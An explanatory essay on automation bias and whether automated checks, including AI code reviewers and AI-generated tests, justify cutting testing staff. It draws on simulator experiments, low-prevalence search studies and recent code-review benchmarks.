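# Automation bias and cuts to testing staff: the evidence on over-reliance on automated checks

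## What automation bias is, and how layers of checking add up

Automation bias is the habit of giving an automated system's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists described it in the 1990s among pilots in flight simulators, and later researchers found it in other work where a computer advises and a person decides, such as reading X-rays. It now bears on a common business decision, which is to add an automated check and then cut some of the testing staff. An automated check is any tool that passes, fails or flags work without a person judging it, from a scripted test to an AI reviewer. Testing staff are the testers, inspectors and risk reviewers whose job is to find faults in other people's work before release. When are these cuts safe, and what makes managers believe that they are?

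### Where the terms come from

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people go wrong with automation into three categories. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting a tool, commonly because it raises too many false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers automate a function, and managers introduce the automation, without due regard for how it affects the people who work with it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. It is also the category closest to a staff cut, because the mistake lies with whoever arranged the work.

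*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces the term "automation bias" to Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who studied pilots in a simulated flight. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on her research with Mosier, the psychologist Linda Skitka divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. A commission error is acting on a wrong output although contrary evidence was available. A code reviewer who approves a change with a security hole because the scanner raised no warning has made an omission error. A reviewer who deletes a sound line because the scanner wrongly flagged it, although the documentation open on the next screen shows the line is correct, has made a commission error. An organisation that cuts testing staff exposes itself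 mainly to omission errors, because it is treating the absence of warnings as proof that the work is sound.

Automation complacency, a related idea, means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency in both experts and novices when several tasks competed for their attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

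Alberdi and colleagues report that the psychologist Neville Moray objects to the word "complacency" because it blames operators when the fault often lies in the tool. They also report Wickens and Dixon's argument that people may knowingly depend on an imperfect aid to save attention for other work. This seems right up to a point, since someone with ten other jobs and a tool that is almost never wrong may be using their attention sensibly. Any charge of over-reliance therefore needs a standard, and that standard is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a tool as much as its measured accuracy on the task justifies. Without measuring that accuracy, nobody can say whether people trust the tool too much, too little or about right.

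### What testers, inspectors and reviewers do

A tester runs a product with ordinary and awkward inputs and compares what happens with what should happen. An inspector examines a physical product, or the records of how it was built, against drawings and standards. A code reviewer reads a proposed change to a program before it joins the main version. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) recount in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* that code review began as a formal inspection with set roles and meetings, and has since become a lighter process in which a few colleagues comment in their own time. They cite evidence that greater participation in review is associated with fewer defects after release, though this does not prove that the extra reviewers caused the improvement.

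All of this work needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine the correct result of a test. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 AI-written versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, running each on a million random inputs. Their oracle was a reference program that they had checked separately. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from the reference program's.

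Few products come with a reference program. Often the expected result is in somebody's head or in an incomplete specification. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that when the same process writes the code and the tests, the tests are based on the author's assumptions and confirm only that the program does what its author expected. Checking against a written specification helps, but the specification may be wrong. A scripted test only compares a result with the answer it was given, so it can't detect such a mistake, but a tester who knows how customers use the product can.

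### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose the automated check runs first and people examine whatever it lets through. Let *c* be the tool's recall, the share of real faults that it finds, and let *h* be the share of the remaining faults that people miss. The share that escapes both is

(1 − *c*) × *h*

and each fault in that share is an escaped defect, one that every check missed and that reached users.

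In an invented example, a product has 1,000 defects and people alone miss 30% of them, so 300 escape. The company then buys a tool that finds half of the defects. How many escape after that depends on how the people respond to the tool.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Tool finds | People find | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, missing 30% | – | 700 | 300 |
| Tool, then people as careful as before | 500 | 350 | 150 |
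| Tool, then people who miss 60% of the rest | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Tool alone | 500 | – | 500 |

If the people checking stay as careful as they were, the tool halves the number of defects that reach users. If they rely on the tool and miss 60% of the defects it leaves, as many defects reach users as before the tool was added. If the company removes the people, 500 defects reach users, which is more than when people checked without the tool.

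In general, the gain disappears once the people's miss rate rises to their old rate divided by (1 − *c*), here 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. If the tool's recall is 70%, the break-even rate reaches 100%, so the people could stop looking altogether and the product would be no worse than before the purchase. For a safe removal, then, the tool must at a minimum find as large a share of the defects as the people did, and defects equally serious, since the formula counts a misspelt label and a failed brake as one each. This is a low standard, because the same 70% tool with careful people behind it would let only 90 defects through, against 300 without them. A manager who compares the new arrangement with the past will see no loss, even though the company could have caught 210 more defects by keeping careful people as well as the tool.

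The formula also holds only if somebody fixes everything the tool flags. People dismiss some correct warnings, especially when most warnings are false. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) accounts for this by adding the person's failures when the tool succeeded to the person's failures when it failed. If *d* is the share of correct flags that people dismiss, the escaping share becomes *c* × *d* + (1 − *c*) × *h*. Dismissing one correct flag in ten would raise the 150 in the table to 200.

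### Why the miss rates do not simply multiply

(1 − *c*) × *h* is exact if *h* is the people's miss rate on the faults that the tool missed. It can be wrong if a planner takes *h* from the people's old record, which covers all faults. This assumes that the two layers are independent, meaning that people are as likely to catch a fault that the tool missed as any other fault.

Whether the tool misses a defect is usually a clue to whether people will miss it. Suppose half of the 1,000 invented defects are easy to find and half are hard. People miss 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, which is 300 in all, as before. The tool finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, which is 500 in all, also as before. It leaves 100 easy defects and 400 hard ones. People miss 10 of the easy ones and 200 of the hard ones, so 210 escape, rather than the 150 that simple multiplication gives.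 Their miss rate has risen from 30% to 42%, although they are as careful as before. If the tool instead finds 80% of the hard defects and 20% of the easy ones, its overall recall is still 50%, but only 90 defects escape.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, put this into general form. They gave every fault a difficulty for each method of checking, namely the probability that the method fails to find it. For a fault picked at random,

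P(both miss) = P(tool misses) × P(people miss) + covariance

where the covariance is positive if the same faults tend to be hard for both, and negative if each method is strong where the other is weak. In the invented example it is 0.06 with the first tool, which accounts for the 60 extra defects, and −0.06 with the second. When an organisation applies one method twice, the covariance turns into a variance, which can never be negative. A second round of the same check therefore does worse than multiplication predicts, unless all faults are equally hard to find.

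The paper illustrates this with an experiment in which students looked for 16 faults planted in two simulated railway signalling programs. Of the students, 27 checked the code and 36 tested the program. One fault got past 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code checkers. Littlewood and his co-authors calculated that two rounds of code checking would leave 24.4% of the faults undetected, compared with about 18% if the rounds missed faults independently. One round of checking and one of testing would leave 18.9%, slightly better than the 20.6% expected from independence. The experiment used only 16 faults, and the participants worked separately, so the combined results were calculated rather than observed. They show what a different method of checking can add, but not how people behave when they know that something has already checked the work.

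Bugs that one check misses may be harder for the next check to catch. Ron and colleagues counted 429 inputs on which two or more of their AI-written programs failed together, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. They traced many of these shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Their study repeats a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programs written separately by 27 people also failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Both experiments tested programs rather than checks, which may behave differently, but an unclear requirement can mislead a checker as easily as an author. In a more direct test, Yang and colleagues found that the best AI code reviewer they tried caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that humans had missed. *A model and sensitivity analysis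 of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) notes that analyses of such techniques often ignore the dependencies between them.

The way an organisation arranges work can make independent checks dependent. Ghanem treats independence as a property of a pair of checks, and argues that the pair loses it when a person reads the machine's verdict before forming a view. A second machine can be influenced in the same way. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave AI code auditors notes from an analysis tool, and false assurances in those notes cut the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. Strigini and colleagues compare two procedures in which a doctor either studies an X-ray before looking at a computer's marks or looks at both at once, which is faster but lets the marks influence the doctor's judgement. They also doubt that a doctor's record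 without the computer aid predicts performance with it.

People's miss rate can therefore rise either because the remaining faults are harder to find or because people search less carefully, and the rate alone does not show which. Alberdi and colleagues add another cause, which does not involve trusting the tool too much. A tool with many false alarms uses up time that people would have spent searching. Telling staff to be more vigilant would not make the remaining faults easier to find or restore the lost time.

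### Four links from the tool to the staff cut

Whether a cut in testing staff is safe depends on four links, and good evidence about one of them settles little about the rest.

The first consideration is the check's recall, the share of defects it catches, on the organisation's own kind of work. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark of AI code reviewers, recommends testing such tools on known defects before deployment and using them to assist human reviewers, because a team that relies on the tool alone may let defective code through.

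An automated check can also change how the people working alongside it behave. Skitka found in the laboratory that a tool can help on average and still make people worse at catching the errors it misses.

The invented table shows how managers could draw the wrong conclusion from accurate records. Before the purchase, people found 700 defects. Afterwards the tool logs 500 and careful people find 350, so the staff seem half as productive as before, just when the company is getting the most from them. If they have grown careless they find 200, and the case for cutting them looks even stronger. The number that matters is the count of escaped defects in the last column, which no internal log contains. Those defects come to light later, through users, and some never do.

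The last link is the effect on staffing and skill. A company may dismiss its testers, move them to other work or stop training new ones. Those who remain may lose the ability to do the task unaided once a tool has taken it over, which researchers call deskilling, and *h* then rises even if everyone is trying. Cutting testers also removes a source of information about the tool's recall, because they examined what it had not flagged. The company then has to plant known defects, pay for an outside audit or wait for users to report what the tool missed.

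## Experiments on people who monitor automated systems

People miss a larger share of faults when they search after an automated check, both because the remaining faults are harder to find and because they search less carefully. An experimenter can separate these two causes by deciding in advance which faults the automation will miss. Psychologists have run such experiments since the early 1990s. The early ones used simulated cockpits, and some recent ones use medical images.

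### Watching a steady machine while doing other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. Each person steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The person also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant at a high or low level for some people and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

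After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine whose reliability stayed constant were much worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. The constant routines included poor ones as well as good ones. This suggests that people stop watching a machine because it is predictable, not only because it is good. Most automated checks in a business are predictable in this sense, since the same tool runs on the same kind of work every day.

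The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People then caught failures very efficiently, whether the routine's reliability was constant or changing. This is a problem for a company that is cutting staff, because someone who only watches a tool that usually works is an obvious person to cut. The watching then passes to people with other work to do, and people in the experiment detected failures poorly under those conditions. Each person spent only two hours in the simulator, so we can't tell from the experiment what happens after a year with the same tool.

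### The same faults with and without an aid

Parasuraman and his co-authors compared one kind of automation with another. Finding out how an aid affects people's own searching requires comparing people who have an aid with people who don't. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick did this in an experiment published in 1999.

In one experiment, 80 undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges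 and the map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events that the aid got right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, and the students without it missed 3%. Both groups faced the same events, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the gap. The aided students had stopped checking for themselves, at least some of the time.

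Students who used the aid still did better overall than students working alone. But the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, and the students who used it scored 88.67, so they seem to have added almost nothing to it. Students working alone caught 97% of the events that the aid missed, which shows that people could catch these events but mostly didn't when they had the aid. A manager looking only at the overall scores might miss this and decide to keep the aid and dismiss the student.

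The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

### When faults become rare

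People also come across faults less often after an automated check has removed some of them, and a better tool leaves fewer to find. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 items are faulty, or one in ten. A tool with 95% recall removes 950 of the faulty items, which leaves a person 9,050 items to check. Of those, 50 are faulty, or about one in 180.

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even when no automation is involved. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed it in 2005 with a visual search task, in which people look for a target among other objects. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

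To explain it, researchers use signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell a fault from a sound item (sensitivity) from how much evidence the person wants before reporting one (criterion). Let *H* be the share of faulty items that a person reports, *F* the share of sound items that the person wrongly reports, and *z* the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

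sensitivity = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

In an invented example, an inspector reports 90% of faulty items and 10% of sound ones, which gives her a sensitivity of 2.6 and a criterion of 0. When faults become rare, she reports only 70% of the faulty items and 2% of the sound ones. Her sensitivity is still 2.6, but her criterion has risen to about 0.8. She can tell faulty items from sound ones as well as before, but the share of faults she misses has tripled, from 10% to 30%, because she now wants more evidence before she reports one.

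In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent" (their criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations), but their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, did not reliably change. Professional searchers did not differ significantly from novices. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, since the smaller studies tended to report more extreme results. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and few reviewers at work get feedback like that.

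However, most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and a good automated check can leave faults much rarer than that. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people searching for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Experts at their normal work show the effect too. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe gave specialists the same breast cancers to find in two settings. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the specialists missed 30% of them in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set of images where it was common.

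The shift may be sensible if all errors are equally serious. Among 1,000 items with ten faults, the hypothetical inspector would make 100 errors with her old habits (one miss and 99 false alarms) and about 23 with her new ones (three misses and about 20 false alarms). The shift is harder to justify if the two extra misses are failed brakes.

A rival explanation is that people's attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, after studying 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Both explanations can be partly right, and in either case people miss more targets without having trusted a tool.

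The rarity of events that people must notice unprompted complicates the evidence on automation bias. Students who had Skitka's aid faced such an event only six times in 100. They could have missed these events because they trusted the aid, because the events were rare, or both, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. The distinction may not matter much to an employer, because a good automated check both encourages trust and leaves few events for people to notice on their own.

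### Less time for each item

A smaller staff with the same amount of work has less time for each item. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested how time pressure affects people who are given an AI's advice. Twenty-eight pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each person judged 20 images without the AI and, at least two weeks later, judged them again with the AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

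With the AI's help, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To isolate automation bias, the researchers used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, which a sample needs for one kind of DNA test, and counted the cases in which a person had been on the correct side alone and then followed the AI to the wrong side. There were 38 such cases in 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%. In another 29 cases people followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct one, so those who followed it across the cut-off were wrong more often than right.

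Time pressure did not change how often people followed the AI into a mistake, which happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without. It did seem to make people lean on the AI more. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance as

distance moved from the first estimate ÷ (distance moved + distance remaining to the AI's estimate)

which is 0 for a person who keeps the first estimate and 1 for a person who adopts the AI's. The average rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under the countdown, a statistically significant difference. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which also deals with pathology, likewise reports significantly more reliance under time pressure, and adds that studies measuring such effects on users are still scarce.

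Rosbach and colleagues also suggest that time pressure made the mistakes worse, since the average error in the 19 cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. This is weak evidence because the errors varied so widely within each set of 19 that chance could easily produce a gap of eight points. The experiment also lacked a group who judged the images twice without AI. People's estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, so some of the 38 reversals, and some of the movement that the formula counts as reliance, may be ordinary inconsistency.

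Other experiments on time pressure have had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied more on automation when hurried and another in which they relied on it less. They also concede that a countdown poorly imitates a pathologist's real deadline, which is a pile of specimens to finish. Their experiment tested only commission errors, whereas the main danger in cutting testing staff is omission errors. Time pressure probably makes those worse too, but this experiment doesn't show it.

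### Attempts at a remedy

In another of her experiments, Skitka had 48 students fly the simulator alone and 48 pairs fly it together. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments, and the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems. The pairs made as many omission and commission errors as the students who flew alone. Skitka had expected that this might happen, because people often make less effort in a group. She cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people watching alone.

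Professionals did no better. Mosier and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, found that the bias persisted in trained crews in a cockpit. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and his colleagues had people search in pairs, but the pairs found no more of the rare targets.

The pilots and co-pilots in these experiments sat together and looked at the same aid, so whatever lulled one could lull the other. None of the experiments tested a second checker who works separately and sees neither the tool's result nor the first person's judgment, so they do not show that second checkers are useless.

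Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's recommendations and others that they must. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every recommendation. Neither the order nor the prompt had any effect. A third group learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the aid's six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as the other students. Such training did not help Mosier's professional crews, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

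It makes sense that training would reduce commission errors more than omission errors. A wrong instruction gives a person something to check at a particular moment. To avoid an omission error, a person has to keep searching when nothing has happened, perhaps for hours, and knowing about the bias doesn't make this less tedious.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights and made some of them accountable for their performance. This did not significantly change what the pilots did, so naming someone as responsible for a release may not make that person check more carefully. Pilots who said they personally felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers found this pattern afterwards, so it may only mean that careful pilots feel responsible.

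The most promising remedy, which researchers call cognitive forcing, is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Liu and Gao, reviewing the research on people, report that this reduces over-reliance, whereas explanations of the AI's answer can increase it. They say explanations do help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Cognitive forcing requires the person to do the whole job first, so a company that bought the tool to save reviewers' time loses most of that saving.

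*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes people's tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn. Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including forcing people to slow down. The only one that worked was breaking up the long stretches of rare targets with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, though this also increased false alarms. Misleading feedback can work too. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on breast images in which exaggerated reports of people's misses made them report too many cancers instead of too few.

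A company that plants known faults to measure its tool's recall could also tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This would be a better policy than lying to employees about their mistakes. Someone would have to make convincing faults and remove them before release, which is also skilled work.

### Is complacency the right word?

Neville Moray objects to the word "complacency" partly because it blames operators. He and Toshiyuki Inagaki also argue that missing a failure does not by itself prove complacency. A person with several things to watch must divide attention among them, and even someone who does this perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to show that the person looked less often than an ideal monitor would. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel object that "complacency" renames the miss without explaining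 it.

Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, makes a similar complaint about the investigation of a fatal crash involving an Uber test vehicle. He argues that the term places the fault in a person's mind when it lies in the circumstances. He accepts that the behaviour occurs, and thinks that anyone asked to supervise a highly reliable machine for long enough will stop paying attention.

The experiments support the critics on one important point. People in the 1993 simulation monitored well when they had nothing else to do, so their poor detection under load seems to come from divided attention rather than character. Skitka's results support the critics less clearly. If her students were sensibly shifting attention from the gauges to other tasks, their steering should have improved, but it did not improve significantly. They also reported as much effort as the students without the aid. Still, they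 scored higher overall by relying on the aid, so a student who wanted a good score with little trouble had no strong reason to behave differently.

The critics seem right about blame, and "complacency" is best used to describe what people do, without judging why they do it. But if sensible people miss faults because they have too much to watch and the tool is usually right, a company can't solve the problem by hiring more careful people. Giving the remaining staff more to watch will increase the misses however conscientious they are. Relying on the tool is sensible for a worker because it saves effort across thousands of items, but it may be expensive for the company, which pays for the one that goes wrong.

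### People who trust machines too little

Many other studies have found the opposite effect, algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. Rosbach and colleagues saw signs of this among their pathologists, who they thought were largely unwilling to accept advice that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the advice was correct. They point out that only 67 of the 560 assisted estimates moved to the AI's side of the cut-off. But the 560 include images on which the AI and the person agreed from the start, so the comparison exaggerates the reluctance.

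Employers have reason to worry about automation bias even if people generally distrust machines, because a person can only reject advice that the machine has given. A programmer can look at a line that a code scanner flags and disagree, but when the scanner flags nothing, the programmer has no particular claim to dispute and moves on. The same reviewer can dismiss too many correct warnings, which raises *d* in the formula for two layers of checking, and search too little where there are no warnings, which raises *h*. Both errors let more defects through, so neither offsets the other. AI reviewers show a similar imbalance. Liu and Gao's code auditors disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances.

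People's opinions of a tool are also a poor guide to how they use it. Skitka's students underestimated their aid's accuracy by 13 percentage points, so they would have seemed too distrustful in a survey, but they missed two in five of the events that the aid failed to announce.

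## AI code review and AI-written tests

A software company that buys an AI code reviewer has to find out for itself how often the tool fails, whereas in a flight simulator the experimenter sets the automated aid's failure rate. Researchers have often scored AI code reviewers by comparing their comments with those of human reviewers, which penalises a tool for pointing out a real bug that the people overlooked. The benchmark CRBugBench (Yang and colleagues, October 2026) instead uses bugs that people had confirmed and fixed.

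### What AI reviewers find and miss

The benchmark has two kinds of bug. Some were pointed out by a human reviewer and fixed by the change's author before the change was merged into the main version of the program. Others were found after merging, and the researchers traced each fix back through the project's history to the change that had introduced the bug. The public part contains 500 tasks of each kind from 98 open-source projects, and 800 more tasks come from two private code repositories at one large company. The researchers used language models for much of the sorting, so they checked 40 bugs by hand and judged 37 valid.

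An AI agent, which can search files and run programs by itself, reviews the project as it stood at the time of the change, without the later history that reveals the fix. Nobody tells it that the change contains a bug. It lists its findings, most serious first, and three language models vote on whether any finding describes the known bug. Recall in the top five is the share of tasks in which at least one of the first five findings describes that bug.

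The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, reached 71.9%, the average of 79.6% for bugs that people caught before merging and 64.2% for those they found only later. If a developer reads only the first finding, those two figures fall to 48.3% and 36.2%. A review by this agent cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older, reached 47.7%, so any figure from this benchmark will go out of date quickly.

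The agents did worse on the company's private code, by up to 25.5%. Yang and his co-authors don't make clear whether this means percentage points or a share of the original score. If the best agent's score fell by the full amount, it would catch about 46% of the bugs if the figure means percentage points, or 54% if it means a share. About a fifth of the gap arises because only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines themselves, compared with 46.1% of the public ones. Another possible reason is that the models were trained on some of the public projects, whereas they can't have been trained on the private code. A company with private code should therefore not plan its staffing around the public score. It could build a similar test from its own past bugs, as the researchers recommend.

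Agents' odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or a trial run. Agents also did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file. Their odds were about half as high for bug fixes as for new features, perhaps because agents mainly check whether the fix works. They were better at catching severe bugs than minor ones. People were relatively better at spotting problems that make code hard to maintain, and a company that removed its human reviewers might not notice for years that it was missing these problems.

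Agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%, so they rarely failed because they looked in the wrong place. Only about 8% of their steps involved running code, so they mostly judged programs by reading them.

The benchmark contains only bugs that people eventually found, so it can't measure how many bugs an agent misses in total. The best agent did 15 points worse on bugs that reviewers had missed than on bugs they had caught, so it may do worse still on bugs that nobody has found. It may also find some of those bugs, but the benchmark wouldn't count them. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms either. The best agent listed about six findings per review, and the judges checked only whether one of them matched the known bug, so the results don't show how much staff time the other five would take.

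### Tests that confirm the bug

Companies also use AI to write tests, and here the usual measures of success can be badly misleading. Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of $100 or more, and a programmer writes this:

```
def price(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

The programmer wrote `>` instead of `>=` by mistake, so a customer who spends exactly $100 gets no discount. A tool then reads the code and writes three tests, taking the expected results from what the code does.

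| Order | Code returns | Generated test expects | Shop's rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| $150 | $135 | $135 | $135 |
| $100 | $100 | $100 | $90 |

Every test passes. The first two alone run every line and both branches of the program, so coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, is 100%, but neither triggers the bug. The third test is worse than no test because it will fail when someone corrects the code.

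This problem is older than language models. EvoSuite, a widely used test generator for Java programs, starts with random tests and refines them to cover as much code as possible, according to *Coverage Isn't Enough* (2025). *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) explains that such tools often record what the program does rather than what it should do, so users have to check the expected results by hand. That is acceptable for regression testing, which checks that a later change hasn't altered existing behaviour, but the tests then protect faulty behaviour as well as correct behaviour. The same paper compared tests for 24 Java projects and found that language models also mainly captured what the code did, although their expected results had more potential to expose faults than EvoSuite's.

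Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often a generated test asserts that a faulty result is correct. They took 145 past changes to three Python libraries (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and planted small faults, such as altered comparisons and constants. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a language model could expose when shown both the correct and the faulty code. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, then wrote tests from the faulty code alone, with up to six attempts to make each one pass.

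| Kind of generated test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | Share of tests, by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault | fails | passes | 2.4–4.8% |
| Enforces the fault | passes | fails | 8.4–16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 41.4–69.5% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9–37.0% |

In the discount example, the tests for $50 and $150 are weak and the test for $100 enforces the fault. The model wrote between three and seven times as many tests that enforced the fault as tests that revealed it. A test that reveals a fault fails at first, and ordinary generators repair or discard failing tests, so even the few useful tests would normally be lost. The researchers kept these tests only to count them.

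Charoosaei and colleagues also followed the enforcing tests through later changes to the same projects, and 83% to 91% still enforced their fault at the end. The project developers' own tests later caught the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, but in only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit. One fault planted in SciPy made an ordinary call produce an error, and the generated test passed only if that error occurred. A developer who later repaired such a fault would see a test fail and have to work out whether the repair or the test was wrong.

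These percentages apply only to tests of faulty code. Most changes in a well-run project are presumably correct, and a test of correct code can't enforce a fault, so the share of harmful tests in everyday use must be lower. A stronger model might also notice when a function contradicts its own description. But the main problem is that tests are accepted only if they pass on the current code, so even a better model's most valuable tests would be thrown away.

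A language model could expose every planted fault once it had the correct code for comparison. Without that code, it lacked a test oracle, which is a way to determine the correct result. One remedy is to work from the requirements instead. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) gave five language models plain-language requirements for ten real bugs in a Java library, without the code. The expected results that the models produced agreed more closely with the requirements than with the faulty program. Ten bugs is a very small sample, and the researchers wrote each requirement after seeing how the bug had been fixed, so it addressed exactly the point in dispute. A real shop's document might say "10% off orders over $100", and somebody would have to ask whether the shop meant "over" literally.

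Another remedy is to compare two programs that should behave alike. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes a tool that ran the same tests on two related data-handling libraries and sent a person any failure that occurred only in the newer one. The tool reported 59 bugs, of which developers confirmed 47. This works well when a second program exists and doesn't contain the same mistake. In both remedies, the knowledge of what is correct comes from outside the code, and in many companies the testing staff supply it. If coverage and the number of passing tests rise after a company buys a test generator, a manager can't tell from those figures whether anyone still supplies that knowledge.

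### What reviewers do with an AI's review

Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their public benchmark. People score 50% by construction, since they caught all of the first kind of bug during review and none of the second. The agent adds 64.2% of the second kind:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 0.821

But the benchmark counts what people caught without seeing this agent's comments. The sum is right only if they would catch just as much with the comments on the screen, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that.

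Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, compared code reviews that developers did with and without an automated review to start from. The 29 developers had 11 years of programming experience on average. The researchers planted 48 problems, from duplicated code to logic errors, in the small programs under review. In one condition, developers worked alone. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which then used GPT-4. In the third, which imitated a perfect tool, they started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote that review, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers it was automated. They analysed 24 reviews in each condition.

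| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | "Perfect" review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the review supplied (average) | – | 42% | 100% |
| Planted problems in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Minutes taken (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT supplied 42% of the planted problems, and reviewers working alone found half. If reviewers given ChatGPT's output had found half of what it missed, the total would have been about 71%. The actual total was 50%, so they found only about 8 of every 58 problems that ChatGPT missed. In the formula for layered checks, the reviewers' miss rate rose from 50% to about 86%, the point at which the tool brings no gain. This calculation is rough because it mixes an average with a median. The problems that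 ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find. Separating that effect from over-reliance would require knowing how often the unaided reviewers found those same problems.

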